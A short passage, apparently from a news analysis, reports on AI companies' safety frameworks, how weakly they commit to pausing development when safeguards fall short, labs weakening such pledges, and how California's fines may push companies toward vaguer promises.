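A company can also bind its leaders in advance by promising to stop if its safeguards fall short. No framework scored above 50 percent for such a promise, and most of the wording left room for discretion. Anthropic then dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally when it replaced its policy in February 2026. It explained its reasons at length, but the change leaves more to its leaders' judgement. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and that some companies now make pausing depend on what competitors do.

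California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies this large, and it gives them a reason to write vaguer promises, since it is hard to violate a framework that says only that the company "may" pause.
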